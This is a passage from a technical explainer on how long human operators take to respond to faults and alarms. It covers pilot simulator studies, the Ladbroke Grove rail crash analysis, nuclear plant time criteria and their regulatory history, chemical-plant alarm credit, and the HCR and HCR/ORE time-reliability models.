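| Autopilot rolls the aircraft quickly | First response | 3.1 s | 4.9 s |
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft quickly | Autopilot disconnected | 3.1 s | 42.8 s |
| Nose drops slowly | First response | 12.5 s | 73.7 s |
| Trim runs away, nose down | First action | 6.1 s | not given |
| Trim runs away, nose down | Circuit breaker pulled | 16.1 s | 160 s |
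| Attitude indicator drifts | Wings level again | 21.7 s | not given |
| Attitude indicator drifts | First diagnosis | 34.8 s | 263 s |

*Recognition time* runs from a fault or cue to the moment the person realises something needs a response. Nobody can observe that moment directly, but it must come before the first response. When the aircraft rolled at 12 to 15 degrees per second, every pilot responded within five seconds, and the median response time was a little under the four seconds that certification tests allowed in practice. For the slow drop of the nose, the median was four times as long. The two faults need much the same first action, so most of the difference probably comes from how soon the pilots could tell something was wrong.

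The attitude indicator shows whether the wings are level. When it drifted, the autopilot followed it and banked the aircraft. Pilots typically had the wings level again after 22 seconds, but took 35 seconds to diagnose the problem. A faint horizon visible between the clouds helped them. Industrial operators sometimes deliberately act before diagnosing. Stanton reports that control-desk engineers who suspected that an alarm needed investigating might first try to correct and cancel it to see what happened.

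The runaway trim was more dangerous because the obvious first action did not fix it. Trim holds the nose steady so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling. A motor kept driving the trim nose-down, and the autopilot hid the problem by compensating at first. Disconnecting the autopilot did not permanently stop the motor, so the pilot had to pull a circuit breaker. The median time to the first action was 6.1 seconds, but that action was not necessarily the required one. In 13 of the 24 flights, the experimenters had to stop the simulation because the aircraft was about to hit the ground or was flying too fast. (The real autopilot would have disconnected itself, but some other autopilots would not.)

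Pilots' strategies also affected their times. In the experiment with 29 pilots, 18 disconnected the autopilot straight away when it rolled the aircraft too far, and their median time was 5.9 seconds. Ten others overrode it by hand and disconnected it later, with a median of 23.0 seconds. Some of these ten wanted to fly through the fault while diagnosing it, which can also help the technician who repairs the autopilot. A slow response may therefore be deliberate. Three pilots never diagnosed a slow pitch fault, and Beringer and Harris excluded them from the averages for that fault.

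People with experience of unusual situations seem to respond faster. In an Airbus A320 simulator, airline pilots took an average of 42.6 seconds to react to unreliable airspeed readings, while test pilots took 23.4 seconds. The study had 16 participants, and Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* calls it small. David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with complex machines, said in Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* that a response that takes 5 to 10 seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in a real flight.

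### Adding up the steps

When nobody has timed a task, an engineer can list its steps, look up a time for each, and add them along the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. This is *critical path analysis*, which project managers use to work out how long a building will take. Each step starts when the last of the steps it depends on has finished:

start of a step = latest finish among the steps it depends on

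finish of a step = start + duration

The predicted response time is when the last step finishes. Steps that a person can do in parallel add time only if they take longer than the steps done alongside them.

Stanton and Baber (2008), in *Modelling of human alarm handling response times*, applied this method to a rail accident. On 5 October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal near Ladbroke Grove in London and collided with a high-speed train, killing 31 people. The collision came 21 seconds after the first alarm. Lord Cullen's public inquiry criticised the signaller for taking about 18 seconds to respond, although Cullen accepted that a faster response could not have prevented the crash.

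The signaller had reasons to hesitate. Every category of alarm had the same "tweet" sound, and only about 1% of alarms required any action. Every train that had passed a red signal in the cases the signaller had dealt with before had stopped soon afterwards. The signaller watched the screen, expecting this train to stop too. Seven seconds after the first alarm, the train entered the next section of track and another alarm sounded.

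Stanton and Baber assumed that a person cannot do two visual tasks at once but can, for instance, press a key while reading. For each step, they used the shortest time available in published work on people using computers. Their critical path has 18 steps in seven groups.

| Steps | Duration | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the alarm, search the alarm page, read the message | 2.94 s | 2.94 s |
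| Find and identify the train, interpret how far it has overrun | 3.63 s | 6.57 s |
| Watch the train, search the alarm page again, read the new message | 1.98 s | 8.55 s |
| Find and identify the train again, conclude that it is not stopping | 2.63 s | 11.18 s |
| Look for a train in its path, judge the conflict | 3.29 s | 14.47 s |
| Decide to change a signal to red, find it on the screen | 2.29 s | 16.76 s |
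| Move the cursor, press the button | 1.77 s | 18.53 s |

The published total is 18.6 seconds because of a 0.1-second error in the running total. Moving the cursor and pressing the button together take less than two seconds. Acknowledging the alarm with a key adds no time, because the signaller can do it while looking at something else.

The close match with the real 18 seconds is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because Stanton and Baber knew the real time when they built it. They also built a version in which the signaller sends a stop message before changing the signal, which took about 24 seconds, and kept the faster one. That choice suits their aim of finding a minimum time, and there is some evidence that the signaller did change the signal first, but the comparison is still not a blind test.

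A bigger weakness is the time the model allows for thinking. Four of the 18 steps involve interpreting, diagnosing or planning, and each is given 0.99 seconds, a figure for simple problem solving at a computer. If each took three seconds instead, the total would rise to 26.6 seconds. The method is fairly solid for reading a message or moving a cursor, where laboratory times carry over well. For a diagnosis that the person has never made before, someone has to estimate the time, and adding that estimate to the times for the other 17 steps does not make it more reliable.

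Stanton and Baber made a second estimate from 13 published studies of alarms in aviation, nuclear power and process control. They took the shortest and longest times for each stage of the response: observing, accepting, analysing, investigating and correcting. The shortest times were 1, 1, 2, 6 and 7 seconds, which add up to 17 seconds, and the longest add up to 90 seconds. None of the studies came from a railway, and few people will be the fastest, or the slowest, at every stage. Most of the studies that timed a complete response reported between 20 and 60 seconds, so 18 seconds was not slow, and Stanton and Baber called it "not just reasonable, but commendable".

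A list of steps can also show where a better design would save time. The signaller, for example, uses many steps to find out what the tweet was about. Kearney, Li and Lin tested more informative alerts on 77 Irish air traffic controllers in *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers' Response* (2016). Some controllers heard the usual beeps, which were the same for three kinds of danger, and others heard beeps with a spoken word such as "conflict" or "altitude". They then marked the aircraft concerned on a picture of the radar screen. Controllers who heard the spoken word were generally quicker.

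Adding up a single time for each step hides how much the times vary. Suppose two parallel steps each independently take either one second or three, with equal probability, so that each averages two seconds. The next step must wait for the slower of the two, which takes three seconds in three cases out of four. The average wait is therefore 2.5 seconds, although a critical path built on averages gives two. To avoid this error, an analyst can have a computer draw a random time for every step, calculate the total, and repeat the process thousands of times. The Idaho laboratory collected its distributions for simulations of this sort. In a worked example of a power blackout, Park and colleagues used measured times for control room tasks but had to assume the times for work elsewhere on the site, including an average of two and a half hours to bring in mobile equipment. A simulation can combine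 measured and assumed times into a smooth distribution, and readers can't tell from its shape which times were measured.

### Recognising a complex situation

Complicated situations don't always call for long chains of thought. In the 1980s, the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult fires and identified 156 decisions. They found signs that the commander had compared options in fewer than one in eight. In more than 80%, the commander had recognised the situation as a familiar type and known at once what to do. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision-making*. If there was time, commanders imagined carrying out the action, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. They took the first action that would work, without looking for the best one.

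In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led a crew into a house to fight what seemed a simple kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant could not explain this but ordered everyone out. The main fire was in the basement, and moments later the floor collapsed.

Klein's finding makes it hard to estimate response time from the complexity of a task. It broadly fits Rasmussen's definitions, because most of the commanders' decisions were rule-based, however complex the fires looked to an outsider. A recruit at the same fire would have had to reason out what to do, or would have stayed inside. The 747 pilots, by contrast, struggled when they did not recognise emergencies they had practised many times.

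The interviews cannot show how many seconds recognition took, because they relied on commanders' memories. Fast recognition is also not always correct, as Frederick's reading of the water level at Three Mile Island showed.

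## How do nuclear and chemical plants decide whether an operator has enough time?

In the 1970s, designers of American nuclear plants often followed a "ten-minute rule", under which they did not rely on operators for any safety action in the first ten minutes after an accident began. *Safety Related Operator Action*, a preliminary study by Bott and Haas at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found no written basis for the rule. Designers frequently used other times instead.

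In 1973 a working group of the American Nuclear Society began turning this habit into a standard, known in draft as ANSI-N660. Its first draft kept the ten minutes. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, voted against that draft because it wanted more automation, and suggested margins as long as an hour. The group admitted that it had no data to justify any particular number, but went ahead because designers and regulators were settling the question case by case and needed a consistent standard.

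### The two time tests

The draft covered actions that operators must take to keep a plant within its design limits during the accidents it is supposed to withstand. The designer had to apply two time tests to each action. If there was too little time to pass them, the designer had to automate the action or change the system to allow more time.

*Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) describes the calculation in the 1981 draft. The designer starts with the time from the event to the moment the plant would exceed a design limit. The designer then subtracts the delay before the first alarm and the time the equipment needs to take effect, such as the delay between starting a standby pump and getting cooling from it. The rest is the time available to the operators.

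*Time test 1* sets aside the first part of that time as a margin, during which the design may not depend on any operator action. The margin lets operators get over the initial shock, check that the automatic systems have worked, diagnose the event and plan what to do. They are free to act sooner, but the safety analysis cannot count on it. The margin is five minutes for Condition II events, which are moderately frequent, such as a pump failure. It is ten minutes for infrequent Condition III events, and twenty for Condition IV events, the rarest and most dangerous accidents that the design has to cover. (A 1976 version had asked for 10, 20 and 20 minutes.)

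*Time test 2* allows at least 45 seconds for each manipulation, including checking a light or meter to confirm that the action has started. It also adds a fixed allowance for noticing that an action is needed and planning it, which is one minute for Condition II events. The designer can leave out this allowance for the first sequence of actions, because the margin in test 1 already covers it.

Suppose a plant would reach its limit 20 minutes after a fault. The first alarm sounds after half a minute, the equipment takes two minutes to work, the margin is ten minutes, and the operators have to make three manipulations:

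time to spare = limit − alarm − equipment delay − margin − 0.75 × manipulations

20 − 0.5 − 2 − 10 − 2.25 = 5.25 minutes

| Minutes after the fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | First alarm |
| 10.5 | Margin ends, and the design may begin to rely on the operators |
| 15.75 | Last moment to start the three manipulations |
| 18 | Last moment to finish them |
| 20 | Plant reaches its limit |

The action passes, so the designer may leave it to the operators. If the designer reclassified the same fault as a Condition IV event, the margin would be 20 minutes and the action would fail by 4.75 minutes, even though the operators' task would be the same. By contrast, the designer could add seven more manipulations to the original example before using up the spare time. The margin and the fixed allowance depended only on the category of the event, and Beare and colleagues estimated that together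 they made up between 30% and 80% of the time the draft required for most sequences of actions.

The tests also use a single number for each time, so passing them does not show how likely a crew is to exceed the time limit.

### What happened when crews were timed

To check the margins, Beare and colleagues timed 24 teams of operators from three electricity companies on a full-scale simulator of a boiling-water reactor's control room. Most teams had four people, and nearly everyone held an operator's licence. The ten events came up without warning among the other exercises in a five-day refresher course, and a computer recorded every switch the teams moved. Each response time ran from the first cue, usually an alarm, to the team's first significant action, so it excludes any work the team still had to do.

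| Event | Margin in the draft | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater controller fails | 5 min | 12 s | 69 s |
| Cooling lost during shutdown | 5 min | 7 s | 57 s |
| Feedwater pump fails | 5 min | 10 s | 55 s |
| Turbine trips | 5 min | 17 s | 54 s |
| Condenser tube leaks | 5 min | 75 s | 322 s |
| Radioactivity in cooling water | 5 min | 112 s | 297 s |
| Condenser loses vacuum | 5 min | 185 s | 387 s |
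| Outside power lost | 10 min | 12 s | 55 s |
| Steam relief valve sticks open | 10 min | 89 s | 350 s |
| Nuclear fuel damaged | 20 min | 7 s | 22 s |

Eight of the ten events fell within the draft's margins at the 95th percentile, the level the working group recommended. The two exceptions do not count heavily against the margins. Beare and colleagues timed the loss of vacuum from the start of the fault rather than from the alarm, because all but one of the teams acted before the alarm sounded. Some of those 387 seconds probably passed before anyone noticed the slow fall in the generator's output. For the leaking condenser tube, the slowest recorded team took 299 seconds, one second inside the margin, and the figure of 322 seconds comes from a lognormal curve fitted to the times. For the relief valve, the slowest recorded team took 262 seconds and the curve gives 350, an even larger gap.

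Severity did not predict response times. Fuel damage, the only Condition IV event, had the longest margin and the fastest responses. Beare and colleagues thought the signals and the task explained response times better than severity did. Fuel damage set off specific alarms, and operators knew the first steps by heart. For the relief valve, someone had to leave the main control boards and read a temperature recorder on a back panel to find out which valve had opened. For the condenser leak, the team had to check several instruments to work out which of four condensers was affected.

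The two severe categories together contained only three events, so this is weak evidence about severe accidents in general. It does undermine the idea that a designer can tell how much time an operator needs from the category of the event. Designers have to predict response times for new tasks, which Beare and colleagues concluded would be difficult because response time depended so much on the task.

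The working group had lengthened the margins for severe events partly because danger causes stress. The simulator could not test this because nobody was in danger, and Beare and colleagues wrote that their data offered "no evidence at all" on it. The group also expected rare events to be harder to recognise, but Beare and colleagues replied that familiarity comes mainly from training. Every operator had studied the large loss-of-coolant accident that reactor designs must withstand, although none had seen one in a working plant.

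The times may also be shorter than a usual crew's, because four people were watching the panels and the first to act stopped the clock. Usually only two or three people ran a reactor. If each person independently has an even chance of being faster than the typical operator, the chance that at least one of four is faster is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%.

A team could also fail and still have a short response time on record. When the feedwater controller failed, water rose in the reactor and triggered an automatic shutdown unless the operators took manual control first. Eight teams did not take control in time. The results still list a response time of 23 seconds for one of them, for turning a switch that is part of the post-shutdown procedure.

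Operators also omitted 33 (5.4%) of the 614 switch manipulations that the written procedures specifically required, although some of the omissions were minor housekeeping. Teams that were quick overall omitted no more steps than slow ones, but the events with the quickest responses tended to have more omissions. Beare and colleagues suspected that operators handled those events from memory and looked up the procedure for the others. They concluded that a time standard was useful but could not be the only basis for assigning a safety action to a person.

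The exercises did not test the figure of 45 seconds per manipulation, because none of the ten events involved a long switching sequence.

### Acting before diagnosing

In the draft's model, operators think first and then act. After the alarm, they recover from the shock, check the automatic systems, identify the accident and find the right procedure before they touch the controls. Beare and colleagues used this model to organise their experiment but thought it was incomplete and probably wrong for some events.

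Interviews with licensed operators and records of real events had shown that operators often respond to symptoms before they have a full diagnosis, much as the pilots with the drifting attitude indicator levelled the wings before they knew what was wrong. Plants required operators to memorise the first actions for particular alarms so that they could act before opening the procedure. Operators may also act partly to see how the plant reacts, and then revise their diagnosis.

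This matters for the time tests because there may be no single moment when thinking ends and action begins. A crew might take a memorised first step after ten seconds, watch the instruments for several minutes, and only then work out which action the plant needs. In Rasmussen's terms, the first step is rule-based and the later one may be knowledge-based. The simulator times in the table are mostly for rule-based steps. A ten-minute margin looks very generous compared with those times, but it may be about right, or too short, for a knowledge-based step.

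### Would real crews be as fast?

The Oak Ridge researchers compared the simulator with real events by searching plant records for the same faults and reconstructing how long operators had taken. Krois and Haas (1985) reported in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* that experienced operators of boiling-water reactors were six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the records, and that their simulator times varied less.

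If this ratio applied to every event in the table, each 95th percentile would be six times as long, and all seven Condition II events would exceed their five-minute margin. The turbine trip, for example, would go from 54 seconds to 5.4 minutes. The relief valve would go from just under six minutes to 35 minutes, far over its ten-minute margin. Only the loss of outside power and the fuel damage would stay within their margins.

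Krois and Haas called the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive, and it would be unwise to use six as a conversion factor. Operators often wrote up their logs after the event and rounded times to the nearest minute, which is too imprecise to measure a response that takes ten seconds. By contrast, in the first comparison for pressurized-water reactors, the other common American design, relatively inexperienced operators took at least as long in the simulator as crews did in real plants. The simulator and plant times were closer when the researchers used records from the plant that the simulator copied.

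Still, simulator times are probably too short, because operators on a training course know that something is about to go wrong. Eight teams responded to the feedwater fault before its alarm sounded, about eight seconds in, and Beare and colleagues doubted that as many would do so on an ordinary shift.

### From draft to standard

The American Nuclear Society published the draft in 1984 as standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*. The standard still required automatic protection or a redesigned system when a safety action failed the time requirements. It also ruled out relying on operators where a single mistake in one manipulation could take the plant past its design requirements. This restriction addresses a weakness of the time tests, which assume that operators act correctly.

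*Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* reports that the working group later compared the time tests with newer industry data. A revised edition followed in 1994. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation, wanted to endorse the new edition. Its endorsement would have settled whether plants should automate more of their operators' work, a question open since 1978.

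The NRC's own advisers objected to the minimum times. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.164* (1995), a letter to the agency's executive director, found "no technical basis" for them and said that comparison with simulator exercises did not show them to be suitably conservative. Three members added that the NRC's staff had relied partly on a set of industry experiments without independent peer review or access to the data. The agency issued a second draft for comment the next year, and its *Draft Regulatory Guide; Issuance, Availability* (1996) invited the public to respond to the committee's objections.

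The NRC closed the question in 2000 without adopting a time criterion. Its *Item B-17* attributes the decision to changes made since the Three Mile Island accident. Plants had improved their training, obtained simulators of their own control rooms, studied their individual risks and introduced symptom-based emergency procedures, which do not require operators to identify the accident first. In 1982 the agency had estimated that new criteria and the resulting automation would cost $72 million. For that estimate, it assumed that practised operators under high stress would fail about once in 100 actions and automatic controls about once in 10,000, and it acknowledged very large uncertainties.

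The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed with closing the question. But in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), it noted that its concern about the standard remained unresolved and asked to see the staff's evaluation before any endorsement.

Despite this, the American Nuclear Society reaffirmed the 1994 edition of the standard, *ANSI/ANS-58.8-1994*, in 2001, 2008 and 2017. According to a summary by GlobalSpec, a seller of technical standards, its times are minimums for plant design, not targets for operator training. The society reaffirmed the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), in October 2024. This edition covers how plants identify actions with a time limit and how they calculate, validate, track and document the time.

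### What regulators look for now

American regulators look at the particular action and the evidence for it. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) explained that the agency used the standard's 1984 edition as guidance, but that a plant could propose times from another source if it had analysed human performance. Reviewers typically examine what the operators have to do, which instruments show that the action is needed, what route the operators take through the plant, and whether heat or other harsh conditions will interfere. They also check the procedures, training and extra staff or equipment, how much the action matters to the plant's overall risk, and how long it would take to recover from a plausible mistake.

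At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, operators had to switch the emergency cooling pumps to a different water supply before a storage tank ran low. The approved scheme involved more than ten manual actions, which at 45 seconds each would take over seven and a half minutes. In 1996 the plant changed the procedure and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small leak. It had tested crews on its simulator, but the simulator could not reproduce the worst case, in which a valve failed to close, so the tests left out the extra steps that the valve would require. The analysis also made no allowance for plausible errors. The NRC found that the plant had not justified the shorter time.

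In 1995, engineers at the Prairie Island nuclear plant in Minnesota found that an emergency pipe might not supply enough cooling water after an earthquake. The plant planned for operators to shut off less important equipment, and assumed they would have time because a canal would keep supplying water for at least an hour after the earthquake. But the canal wasn't built to withstand earthquakes. The NRC took enforcement action. Optimistic assumptions about the plant, as well as about the operator, can make an operator's task look feasible.

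Under later guidance, the NRC's human-factors reviews include important human actions and plant modifications (NRC, 2016). NRC inspection guidance also says that a plant should quickly resolve equipment problems that force it to temporarily substitute a manual action for an automatic one. Licensed operators must pass an operating test every year (NRC, 2024), but passing a general test does not prove that a crew can complete a particular action in time.

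### Alarms in chemical plants

Chemical companies face the same problem when they decide how much protection an alarm provides. Many use *layer of protection analysis*, in which engineers multiply the frequency of a dangerous fault by the probability that each independent safeguard will fail. If cooling fails once in ten years and the operator fails to deal with one such alarm in ten, the fault gets past the operator about once in a hundred years. Engineers can count this tenfold reduction only if the operator has enough time to respond.

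A common minimum for the time available is ten minutes. In its 2001 handbook on the method, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, suggested a failure probability of 0.1 for a simple, well-documented action with clear indications and ten minutes to respond, and 0.01 with 40 minutes. But under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, a safeguard that depends on the plant's ordinary control system can be credited with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. The failure probability assumed for the response to an alarm from that system therefore cannot be lower than 0.1, however long the operator has.

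These are round planning figures, like the nuclear margins. The Oak Ridge results are a reason to treat them cautiously, because the same amount of time may be ample for one alarm and barely enough for another. The relief valve and the loss of outside power had the same ten-minute margin, but operators typically took seven times as long to respond to the valve.

If the designer of the invented chemical plant removed the automatic cut and relied on the operator instead, the operator would have only the 70 seconds after the alarm to act. Under the ten-minute convention, the designer could claim no credit for the alarm and would have to keep the automatic cut.

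A designer can sometimes give the operator more time by moving the alarm. Suppose the level in a tank rises by 2 centimetres a minute and the inlet valve takes three minutes to close. An alarm set 20 centimetres below the brim sounds ten minutes before the tank overflows, which leaves the operator seven minutes to start closing the valve. Setting it 26 centimetres below the brim gives the operator ten. But the lower alarm will also go off more often when nothing is wrong, and operators who hear many such alarms learn to wait and see, as the signaller at Ladbroke Grove did.

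## Do the three levels of behaviour predict who responds in time?

A ten-minute rule treats nine minutes as too little time and eleven as enough, but engineers who estimate a nuclear plant's overall risk need a probability for every action that operators might fail to take. For actions with a deadline, they use the *non-response probability*, the chance that a crew has not responded by the deadline. A *time-reliability curve* gives this probability for each amount of time available.

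In 1984 Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic produced a set of these curves for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American electricity industry's research body. Their Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model had separate curves for skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. The model appeared a year after Rasmussen had warned against premature quantification.

### One curve for each level

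The model compares the time available with the time a typical crew needs:

r = time available / median response time

The non-response probability is then

P = exp(−((r − C)/A)^B)

The constants A, B and C depend on the level of behaviour. C is the earliest time any crew responds, as a fraction of the median response time. A and B determine how quickly the other crews respond after that.

| Level | A | B | C | P at r = 1 | P at r = 2 | P at r = 3 |
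|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.407 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Rule-based | 0.601 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.791 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

All three curves give one half at r = 1, as they must at the median. The level therefore does not tell an analyst how long a task takes, only how much longer than the median the slow crews take. The analyst has to get the median from another source, such as a simulator or an operator's estimate. With three times the median available, a crew is about 240 times as likely to be late on the knowledge-based curve as on the skill-based one. At five times the median, the skill-based curve gives a failure rate of about 4 in 100 million, which is too low to check on a simulator.

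*Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen's SRK model* (He and Söffker, 2023) reproduces a decision tree by Hannaman that an analyst could use to choose a curve. The analyst answers up to six questions: whether the operation is routine, whether the crew understands the situation, whether the task requires a procedure, and whether that procedure is available, understood and familiar.

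The analyst then adjusted the median for the crew's experience, their stress and the quality of the control room's interface:

adjusted median = nominal median × (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)(1 + K₃)

Kancev and Hausherr (2025), in *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, list the values.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Experience (K₁) | Advanced −0.22, good 0, insufficient 0.44 |
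| Stress (K₂) | Normal 0, heavy workload or potential emergency 0.28, serious emergency 0.44 |
| Interface (K₃) | Excellent −0.22, good 0, sufficient 0.44, poor 0.78, extremely poor 0.92 |

An inexperienced crew in a serious emergency with an extremely poor interface would take about four times the nominal median time (1.44 × 1.44 × 1.92). The model also had a value for crews under so little stress that they are barely alert. Kancev and Hausherr print it as −0.28, which is probably a sign error because it would make a drowsy crew faster than an alert one.

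In an early worked example, a pressurized-water reactor fails to shut down automatically, and the crew has about 79 seconds to insert the control rods by hand. The example assumes a nominal median response time of 25 seconds, 10 to detect the failure and 15 to act, but gives no source for these numbers. Adjusting for the stress of a potential emergency raises the median to 32 seconds. The ratio of available time to median response time, r, is then 79/32, or 2.47, and the skill-based curve gives a failure probability of 0.003. Without the adjustment the probability would be 0.0002, so the extra seven seconds make failure about 17 times as likely.

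The choice of level mattered even more. The example treats the task as skill-based because the crew would recognise the event and had practised clear procedures for it. But Rasmussen defined rule-based behaviour as recognising a situation and applying a procedure. The rule-based curve gives 0.06, about 21 times the skill-based figure, and the knowledge-based curve gives 0.13.

### What the experiments found

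EPRI tested the model in its Operator Reliability Experiments, which timed crews on training simulators for boiling-water and pressurized-water reactors. *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology. Part II* (Moieni, Spurgin and Singh, 1994) describes software that grew out of this project. The software recorded when each simulated fault began, when alarms sounded and when operators acted, and combined these times with observers' notes and crew interviews. EPRI automated the work because the original method took too much labour.

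*Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program* (Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin, 1988) reported that the model's basic hypotheses were "partially valid" and needed more work. Spurgin, who had helped develop the model, led the final report in 1990. Its results did not support separate curves for the three levels, or the adjustments for experience, stress and interface. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) concluded that using the original model was "not defensible".

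The reason was that the experiments could not verify the model's assumptions, though they did not show them to be false. The simulators tested the effect of stress poorly, as they had at Oak Ridge, and licensed crews may differ too little in experience for its effect to show. The lack of verification is a more serious problem for the three levels, because an analyst using the model had to choose one of them, and that choice could change the answer a hundredfold.

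The Oak Ridge exercises give another reason to doubt that the three levels predict who responds in time. On the HCR curves, the 95th percentile response time should be about 1.7 times the median for skill-based behaviour, 2.6 times for rule-based and 3.6 times for knowledge-based. At Oak Ridge the ratio ranged from 2.1 to 8.1, and it was highest for the loss of cooling during shutdown, where the median was only seven seconds. Even a moment's distraction is long relative to a seven-second response, so practised responses can vary the most relative to their median.

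### A curve without levels

EPRI's replacement, known as HCR/ORE, has a single formula:

P = 1 − Φ(ln(Tw/T½)/σ)

T½ is the median response time. Tw is the time left to diagnose the problem and decide what to do after the analyst subtracts the time needed to carry out the action. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The formula assumes that response times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. About one crew in six takes longer than e^σ times the median, which is 1.5 times the median if σ is 0.4 and twice the median if σ is 0.7.

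The level of behaviour determined the spread of response times in the old model, but in the new one the spread depends on the type of reactor and on how the cues are timed relative to the moment when the crew has to act. EPRI distinguished three patterns, in which the crew has to respond to an alarm or reading immediately, wait until a reading crosses a threshold, or act before a reading reaches a limit.

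These patterns would plausibly affect the spread. If a procedure requires crews to act when the pressure reaches a certain value, those who are watching will act at about the same moment, and the plant largely determines their response time. A limit gives crews more choice about when to act. The NRC gives the example of a system that injects a liquid to shut down a boiling-water reactor. Crews must start it before the pool that absorbs steam from the reactor reaches 43 °C. Some start it as soon as they can, and others wait until the pool is almost that hot. Their times may be many minutes apart even if they understood the situation equally fast. Rasmussen's levels cannot capture this difference, because both groups are following a rule.

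EPRI recommends finding T½ and σ by timing the plant's own crews on its simulator. If that isn't possible, the analyst can ask operators for estimates or borrow results from the original experiments. EPRI acknowledges that operators seldom have a good sense of how long they will take, except for a few prompt actions. But they may know the temperature or water level at which they would act, and engineers can calculate when the plant would reach it.

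Moieni and colleagues illustrate the first method with six crews, who responded after 15, 25, 29, 63, 141 and 174 seconds. To fit the curve, an analyst takes the natural logarithm of each time. The average of the logarithms is 3.92, which corresponds to a median of e^3.92, or about 51 seconds. Their standard deviation, 0.99, is σ. If the crews have 200 seconds, then

P = 1 − Φ(ln(200/51)/0.99) = 0.08

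All six crews responded within 174 seconds, but the curve predicts that 8% of crews would take longer than 200 seconds. Using the curve this way is reasonable, because six timely responses are weak evidence that slow ones are rare. Even if a third of all crews were too slow, a sample of six would include no slow crews about 9% of the time.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the slowest crew. Without that crew, the median falls to about 40 seconds, σ falls to 0.88, and the predicted failure rate drops from 8% to 3%.

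### From a probability to a time limit

A designer usually wants to turn the formula round, starting from the share of crews who should respond in time and working out how long to give them:

Tw = T½ × e^(zσ)

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the chosen share. It is 1.645 for 95%, 2.326 for 99% and 3.090 for 99.9%. The table shows the results for a median of 60 seconds and three assumed values of σ.

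| σ | 95% respond in time | 99% respond in time | 99.9% respond in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 116 s | 152 s | 207 s |
| 0.7 | 190 s | 306 s | 522 s |
| 1.0 | 311 s | 614 s | 1,319 s |

With σ at 0.7, the limit that 95% of crews meet is more than three times the median, and the limit that 99% meet is about five times. The spread can matter as much as the median. For a median of one minute, raising σ from 0.4 to 1.0 increases the limit that 99% of crews meet from two and a half minutes to over ten.

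In the invented chemical plant, suppose that drills with a clogged meter gave a median response time of 20 seconds after the alarm and a σ of 0.7. A 60-second countdown would then be too short for about 6% of operators. For 99% to respond in time, the limit would have to be 102 seconds, but the vessel is not safe with a countdown longer than 70 seconds. At 70 seconds, about 4% would still be late. The formula therefore shows the designer that no time limit satisfies both requirements.

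The time available may also be uncertain, because it depends on calculations of how fast the plant heats up or loses water. The NRC criticised HCR/ORE for ignoring this. If the time available also follows a lognormal curve, its spread combines with the crews' spread:

total σ = √(σ_crew² + σ_plant²)

If the median response time is 60 seconds, the time available is exactly 190 seconds and σ_crew is 0.7, about 5% of crews respond late. If the time available instead varies around a median of 190 seconds, with a σ_plant of 0.4, the total σ is 0.81 and about 8% respond late.

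### Late answers and wrong answers

HCR/ORE calculates the probability that a crew has not started the right response in time. It assumes that every crew will diagnose the fault correctly given enough time. The analyst adds a separate probability for slips in execution, such as turning the wrong switch, but the formula has no term for a crew that confidently does the wrong thing.

More time does not fix a mistake of that kind. Moieni and colleagues mention a plant where an error in a written procedure left 14 or 15 crews unable to restore the main water supply to the steam generators. Someone who fitted a time-reliability curve to those crews might conclude that they needed a longer time limit, but they needed a corrected procedure, which the company provided.

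EPRI therefore offered a second method, the cause-based decision tree, for actions with plenty of time. It warned that extending the lognormal curve to these actions "could be extremely optimistic". Analysts using the decision tree consider eight ways operators could fail. Four concern information, which operators may not have, may not attend to, may misread or may find misleading. The other four concern the procedure. Operators may skip a step, misinterpret an instruction, get its logic wrong or deliberately depart from it. Time matters in this method mainly because it gives the crew or newly arrived colleagues a chance to catch the error.

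Outsiders cannot easily check the lognormal shape because the data are proprietary. EPRI reported that it fitted the experiments "reasonably well", but the NRC asked for a fuller explanation of the evidence. In the example with six crews, the time limit that 99% of crews should meet is about 510 seconds. This is nearly three times as long as the slowest crew took, so it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape. Leaving out the slowest crew lowers the limit to about 300 seconds.

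Running more crews through the same exercise would only partly help. The NRC also wanted analysts to vary the scenario, because a simulator session tests one version of an accident and a real accident may unfold differently. It doubted that plants would run enough sessions to cover these variations. Without them, analysts would have to apply a few results to many situations, and a method meant to rely on a plant's own data would become generic in practice.

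### Generic curves and surviving labels

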